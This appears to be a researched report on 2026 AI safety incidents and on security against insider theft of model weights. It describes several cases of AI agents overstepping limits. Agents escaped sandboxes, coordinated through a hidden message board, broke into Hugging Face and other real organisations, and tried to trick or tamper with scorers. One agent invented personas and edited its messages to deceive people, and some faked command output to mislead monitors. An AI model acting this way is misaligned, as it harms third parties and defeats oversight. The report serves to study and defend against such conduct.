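Largely because agents inherited their users' permissions, an agent could get roughly as much computing power as its user could, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely. But the best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read it. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, although the monitors varied in quality.

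METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. To survive, an agent would have had to get a long series of decisions right, and agents made too many obvious mistakes. METR's researcher at Anthropic estimated that a badly misaligned Claude trying to do anything meaningful there would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

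METR judged that AI models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. It based this on evidence that the companies had some power to redact, and it did not report finding a rogue deployment at any of them. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" in places and says that models now have all three, which makes METR sound more certain than it was.

The reassuring half of the conclusion is more likely to be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report had appeared by early December. It has since published narrower studies, including those of OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's research speed, but neither updates the conclusion about all four companies.

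The first report may have covered a stronger model than its date suggests, because Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, eight days into the assessment period. METR asked for the most capable internal models but did not say whether Mythos Preview was one of them. Even if it was, Anthropic has since built several stronger models, and the other companies have advanced too.

### How much of this work the companies monitor

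In mid-July, Anthropic's monitoring ranged from every reply in some kinds of agent work to a tiny sample of other traffic. On 31 August, the company said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. "Most" is vague, but the overall percentage would matter less than any extension to some of the company's most sensitive clusters, where it had previously acknowledged gaps.

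The best figures for OpenAI come from an outside test described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). For three weeks in July and August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They had access to the company's internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page internal report, which focused mainly on how much agent work the company monitored and whether an agent could interfere with the monitoring.

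The share of OpenAI's internal agent traffic that was eligible for monitoring depended on how staff reached the model. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. For agents that used the Responses API, the company's general programming interface, METR estimated the share at roughly 75% to 94%. That estimate covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR considered it quite uncertain in both directions.

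A monitor did not necessarily read all the traffic that was eligible for monitoring, so these figures are best treated as upper limits. They also describe the system on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, and METR did not establish what the expanded system covers. Still, the difference between the two routes illustrates that a company can easily attach a monitor to one standard product that everyone uses, but has more trouble with the many programs its own engineers write. Those programs are likely to include some of the more unusual and autonomous agents.

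Outside testers found gaps in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

Google DeepMind's million tasks are a count rather than a share, so they do not show how much of its agents' work went unexamined.

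Higher monitoring coverage would not have stopped Anthropic's unmonitored agent from deleting the jobs, because an offline monitor could only have reported the deletion afterwards. To stop an action, a company needs a control that blocks it before it takes effect.

Anthropic has added several internal safeguards. It puts its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or has an automatic classifier check their actions, and an automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It has also cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. An agent with permission to restart a training job on one of these clusters could still do so, but it could not send files to an outside computer unless someone had opened a route or the agent had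 found a way around the block.

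## What harm have models done during training and testing?

In 2026, agents reached outside computers in both of these ways. OpenAI's agents found a way around a block and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models attacked several real organisations during tests that had an open internet connection nobody at the company knew about. The UK AI Security Institute then had its own incident. All of these attacks happened during tests of hacking ability.

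### OpenAI's hacking test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a security flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, known as a flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking. It relied on the sandbox to keep the agents from reaching anything outside the test.

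The sandbox had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them download it through Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran on its own computers. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents from many separate training and test runs shared one login to it.

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with its full safeguards. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

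The research model did most of the damage. A study by METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release" when it first disclosed the incident, then clarified a week later that the model was a prototype for internal use only.

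### Early signs in May and June

OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble back to training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. After searching for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed.

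On 12 May, another agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone could now exchange messages.

By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's report does not explain what the team did next.

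Training continued regardless of what the team did. The research model trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, so it could have learned from both. It had probably encountered this use of Artifactory before it took ExploitGym in July.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

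A hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the responders may have thought that tracing the alert to the test explained it. But they had also learned that agents were communicating with one another and using a shared company service to reach other systems, neither of which was part of the test. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including no reasoning from its employees. That seems fair here, because the reasons for letting the run continue would be among the most useful things for other companies to know.

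### The outage and the restart

The agents carried on for another week. Late on 4 July, they overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

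OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. The leaders therefore treated the outage as a security flaw they could repair. But an internal team had seen agents using the board in late May, and on-call responders had seen it on 27 June. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating for almost two months to get around the company's restrictions, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off.

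The repair held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Greenblatt reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that worked across ExploitGym. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

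### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the agents in the attack already had the flags they needed, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. METR and Redwood found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

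The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's own version did not check the method, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

On 10 July, an agent found the logins of 14 Hugging Face users, which were already exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

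Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator control of a cluster on it.

A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face logins in files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

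The attack affected a company that had no part in the test, and agents also used people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to end the test. It began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint from that family.

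### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026).

All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have internet access, and neither company knew. Claude therefore had no need to break out of anything, and each incident involved a different model:

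- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs, it attacked the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of customer or other production data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
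- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the target was real and stopped.

None of the affected organisations had detected these attacks and contacted Anthropic. The company's first search also missed a fourth incident, the January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

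### The UK institute's deliberate connection

At the UK institute, staff had deliberately turned on internet access. They wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, and they expected the agents to use the connection to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

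In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

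On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm and published its account on 4 August.

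### How much does weak containment explain?

A properly isolated environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company itself says, and presumably Meta's too. The UK institute could have let its agents connect only to the sites they needed. In these cases, the developers or testers either made a mistake or accepted a risk that had grown as models improved.

A case like OpenAI's is harder to prevent, because the agents got out by finding flaws that the software's maker did not know about. A company can check that it has set up a sandbox correctly, but it cannot check for every unknown flaw. It can still limit what an agent gains by finding one. In OpenAI's case, agents from many different runs had the same login to one service with internet access, which increased what an agent could gain.

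Weak containment let the models reach real targets, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. In the UK test, agents had open internet access in all 122 runs, yet stayed within bounds in 112 of them.

### How much do impossible tasks explain?

Many agents in ExploitGym may have had no honest way to finish their task. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

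This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to look for other routes. Some of the 198 tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned.

The UK evidence is more mixed. Errors in some of the institute's instructions led agents to treat the challenge as impossible to complete within its limits. But in other runs, agents attacked outside targets even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

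Faulty tasks can do more lasting damage in training, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI measured these trends after the incident by having monitors search the model's written reasoning. The increase is consistent with training having taught the model to act this way, but a trend in one run does not prove it.

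### Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments

Anthropic tested this idea more directly in an experiment it described on 31 August. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. Monitors had caught models cheating in some of these environments during at least one actual training run, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating.

The company then placed the trained model in simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face and UK incidents. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so they could not harm anything real. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on making biological weapons if this would satisfy a scorer. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring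 so it could cheat.

For comparison, Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several models that were already public. None of them behaved as badly.

The earlier version is a more useful comparison than the public models because it differs from the trained model only in the additional training. The public models also differ in many other ways. A stricter comparison would use a copy trained for just as long on 80 sound environments, which would separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's August post does not mention such a copy.

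The experiment shows that a high concentration of cheating can produce behaviour much like that in the real incidents, but not that a smaller amount, mixed in with many sound environments, caused them. Anthropic says only that flaws in its training environments may have contributed.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and the training method. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training setup. By contrast, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that training two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding environments that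 allowed cheating did not produce severe misbehaviour of other kinds.

### How much do the models' own tendencies explain?

OpenAI's published records suggest that its agents went beyond their instructions when they attacked Hugging Face. Their task in ExploitGym was to break into a particular program, and several wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task or unauthorised. Some experts thought there was little to explain, because in their view the agents had followed poor instructions from OpenAI. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, another LessWrong post, quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said that the model "was doing what it was asked". The post disagrees with him.

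One such agent paused for this reason. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Other copies of the same model refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Differences between models are clearer in the UK test. Agents using Mythos 5 acted against outside targets in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 runs (3%) for agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Still, the internet connection is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because every agent had one.

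Anthropic has also changed its view of its own incidents. On 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In a later, longer assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It identified two faults in Claude's behavior: biased reasoning, in which Claude read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

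The company reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and slightly changing what they saw. When the changes made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence left no doubt. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

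When Anthropic restarted the internal research model, the model usually continued the attack. It had earlier stopped on its own, which made it look the most responsible and left Anthropic cautiously optimistic in July, but that result may have been luck.

Training on faulty tasks does not easily explain all of Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in the model's training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

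A model's behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions it receives. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and scaffold it uses for ChatGPT, and found that this could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that testing the models without these safeguards was much more dangerous than offering them to customers.

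The best explanation combines all of these causes. Training probably made the models too willing to do anything for a score, and tasks they could not finish honestly led them to look for another way. Poor containment then let them reach real targets. But there is no good evidence that any of these models had a goal beyond succeeding at its task. Agents in the OpenAI incident tried to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to try to deceive people.

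### Pauses in training and testing

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework.

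The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company had separately stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the new safeguards.

Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments and its hacking tests for several weeks. The two companies' responses therefore differed less than the August coverage suggested, although OpenAI paused whole training runs while Anthropic removed only the riskiest tasks from training. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some of those tasks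 were still awaiting human review.

### Changes to containment, shutdown and training

OpenAI has cut off its high-risk training and test runs from the internet, including indirect routes through other services. Agents in these runs can use only saved web content, and only when a task needs it. The company also removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, so an agent that gets past one layer still faces the other.

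OpenAI also changed the rule for stopping a run. Monitors now check the reasoning and actions of its stronger models during training and tests that involve tools, and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this change, the 27 June run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down every run of a given test across the company, and to end runs automatically if staff do not respond.

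Anthropic's new classifier checks what an agent is about to do in a test, blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

Both companies are also trying to remove the rewards for cheating. OpenAI is training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken. Anthropic had already rebuilt its system for creating and reviewing training environments in April, and it now requires each repaired environment to pass a new review before being used again. It began the rebuild partly because it found runs that had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

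For outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now has a set of rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check this before each one starts.
- Testers first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, so that they can fix any weaknesses.
- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack.
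- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Under the rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The UK institute is making similar changes, with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way.

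### Which changes have the companies tested?

The companies have published test results for several safeguards. Some of the safeguards are new, and others already protected customers but were missing from the tests that went wrong.

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning | Records of the Hugging Face incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
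| OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions | Sample of runs from the incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | Behaviour from its own incidents | Caught it reliably |
| Anthropic's automatic checks for coding agents | Its three main incidents | Would have blocked two |
| Anthropic's new offline monitors | Its own incidents | Missed the Mythos 5 attack and caught the others |

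The companies ran these tests themselves, mostly on incidents they already understood. OpenAI, for example, used its knowledge of the attack to improve the monitors in its investigation. A monitor may do well on such a test and still miss an attack of a different kind. In their study of the incident, METR and Redwood did not check how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because their agreement with the company did not cover this.

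In the one clear failure in the table, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, and the offline monitor classified the attack as harmless as a result. Monitors that rely on what a model writes can be misled in this way.

Agents may also be able to falsify the records that monitors read. METR and Redwood found that agents had deliberately faked command output in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the cases they saw were obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they refer to the same logs.

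OpenAI says it used the pause to test the security of its research systems, but it has published no detailed results for the new network controls. There are also no public results showing how the 30-minute rule works in a real emergency. OpenAI was still building its automatic shutdown tools in August.

Anthropic has tested its newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real internet. Even so, testers still need to keep a model in a sandbox if it attacks in 30% of such runs.

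## Could an insider steal or misuse an unreleased model?

A sandbox restricts the model but does little to stop an engineer who runs the machines it sits on. That engineer is an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner who could use authorised access to cause harm. An insider could take a copy of the weights elsewhere, or use the model where it is for something the company would forbid.

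Stealing a model is harder than misusing one, and much harder to undo. The thief has to get a very large file past the company's defences and then find computers that can run it. After that, the company can't switch the model off or see what it is doing. Misusing a model takes only an account, which the company can close. For instance, when contractors used a stray API key to reach Mythos Preview, Anthropic could cut them off because the weights had never left its computers.

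### Why the weights are worth stealing

The standard study of this kind of theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) wrote after interviewing 32 experts. It explains that weights are appealing partly because training a model costs far more than running a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The thief would also need to know how the network is laid out, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

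People outside the company can't pay to use an unreleased model, which gives thieves another reason to steal it. The model may also be harder to guard, because every checkpoint is another copy to steal.

Most people who use a model don't need access to its weights, so a company can let thousands of people use a model that very few of them could copy. Researchers who train the model are harder to restrict, because they load, change and save checkpoints as part of their job. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, although the speaker expects companies to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

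### RAND's five security levels

RAND and its co-authors found 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive helped write the study. They then defined five security levels. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a company could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets and put in moderate effort.
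3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. The world's most capable state hackers, in their routine operations.
5. The same state hackers, when the theft is one of their top priorities.

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, so a company at level 2 might keep out a competent outside hacker and still lose its model weights to a disgruntled engineer.

The levels are a useful common scale, but "insider" covers people with very different opportunities. A recruiter with a company laptop and an engineer who maintains the storage system are both insiders, but only the engineer works close to the weights. Foreign governments can also recruit or threaten employees, so a company aiming for level 4 or 5 has to expect insiders acting for a state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public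 knowledge.

RAND's ratings are also expert judgements, and only two of the 32 people it interviewed specialised in insider threats. But some of its advice hardly depends on the ratings. RAND told companies to start at once by reducing the number of people authorised to access weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks.

### How a cap on outgoing data slows a thief

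The size of a frontier model's weights makes them harder to steal over a network. The weights take up terabytes of storage, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Stealing them over the network then takes at least as long as the file size divided by the permitted speed.

Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. A thief might also shrink the copy to a quarter of that size by storing each weight less precisely, at some cost to the model's quality. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular company:

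| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Even a strict cap on outbound data can leave room for ordinary use, because text takes up little space. A million 1,000-word answers come to roughly 6 gigabytes, or less than 1 megabit per second if spread evenly over a day.

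The cap has to apply to total outgoing traffic, or a thief could send pieces of the file by several routes. Companies also have legitimate reasons to move checkpoints quickly, such as starting a model in another data centre, and an insider is likely to know which connections are exempt from the cap. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk.

A cap also only slows a theft, and prevents it only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. It is therefore much less useful to a company that reviews its logs once a month than to one that has an alarm.

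### What insiders have taken so far

#### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models. The department does not list any model's weights among the stolen secrets.

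Ding uploaded the documents to a personal cloud account. The original 2024 indictment said that he first pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs. That method works for documents but could not be used to move terabytes of model weights. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

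In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

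On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing as of 19 October, when MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network.

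Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which said the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, the engineer uploaded documents for most of a year and got them out of Google.

#### Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had been one of its first twenty or so engineers and worked across the whole of its technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied confidential files from a company laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

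xAI says that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. It discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. It also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

The 17 days between the copying and its discovery can be compared with the table above. At 10 megabits per second, 17 days is almost enough time to move the full 2 terabytes, and far more than enough for the smaller copy.

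The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it describes what Li copied as "cutting-edge AI technologies", and later accounts describe source code. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says he is accused of taking the "entire code base". xAI also accuses a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code. Courthouse News reports that one of the engineers allegedly took a recording of a meeting in which Musk spoke.

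On 2 September 2025 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against Li. The order barred him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its secrets, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Bloomberg Law also reported a criminal investigation.

xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI failed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used what the engineers took. She dismissed an amended version in June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. These rulings do not settle whether Li and Fraiture did what xAI says, since at that stage a judge takes the allegations as true.

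Beck Reed Riden points out that even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. When a competitor gets a stolen customer list, the customers start getting calls, but stolen code might improve an AI company's model in ways that nobody outside can trace. A company therefore can't rely on the courts to remedy a theft that its security failed to prevent.

#### Leaks of weights

Both cases concern the knowledge needed to build models, which is vulnerable in different ways from the models themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that design knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding from taking the PDFs, and would probably have done little to stop the theft of a compressed code base.

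RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked beyond recovery. The first was Meta's LLaMA. In early 2023, Meta began giving the model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said it was an older model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

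Both cases involved weights that the developer had given to selected outsiders, and neither involved an employee of the developer. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview used the model through Anthropic's service and did not receive the weights, so they could not pass them on.

There is public evidence that insiders at AI companies steal valuable secrets and that partners have leaked weights, but in none of these cases is an employee known to have stolen the weights of an unreleased frontier model. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company could miss such a theft, or would have reasons to keep quiet if it discovered one.

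### How Anthropic's standard treats people with access

Anthropic's safety framework sorts safeguards into levels called ASLs, and ASL-3 covers its stronger models. The level numbers look similar to RAND's but do not correspond to them. An earlier version of the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect against attackers that included its own employees.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop theft by an employee with any access to systems that process weights, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees had such access.

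Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still contained the exclusion, and defines sophisticated insiders as those who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process weights. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it covers an engineer who knows little about security but could request an hour on such a system, and omits a talented hacker in the sales department without such access. Elsewhere the report mentions only insiders with persistent access, which would exclude fewer people.

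Anthropic's stated reason is that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against governments with the best hacking tools, would take more security than it had achieved. That position is defensible, but it means that under ASL-3 Anthropic promises protection mainly against the employees who would find theft hardest.

Some of Anthropic's controls still get in the way of the excluded group. The February report lists ten, and about half of them are aimed at someone pretending to be an employee. Hardware security keys, for example, defeat fake login pages, and another rule accepts logins only from approved company devices. A real employee has the key and the device. The controls that would trouble a real employee include:

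- a second employee who must approve each request for access to weights
- caps on the speed at which data can leave sensitive systems
- technical limits that stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's secure area
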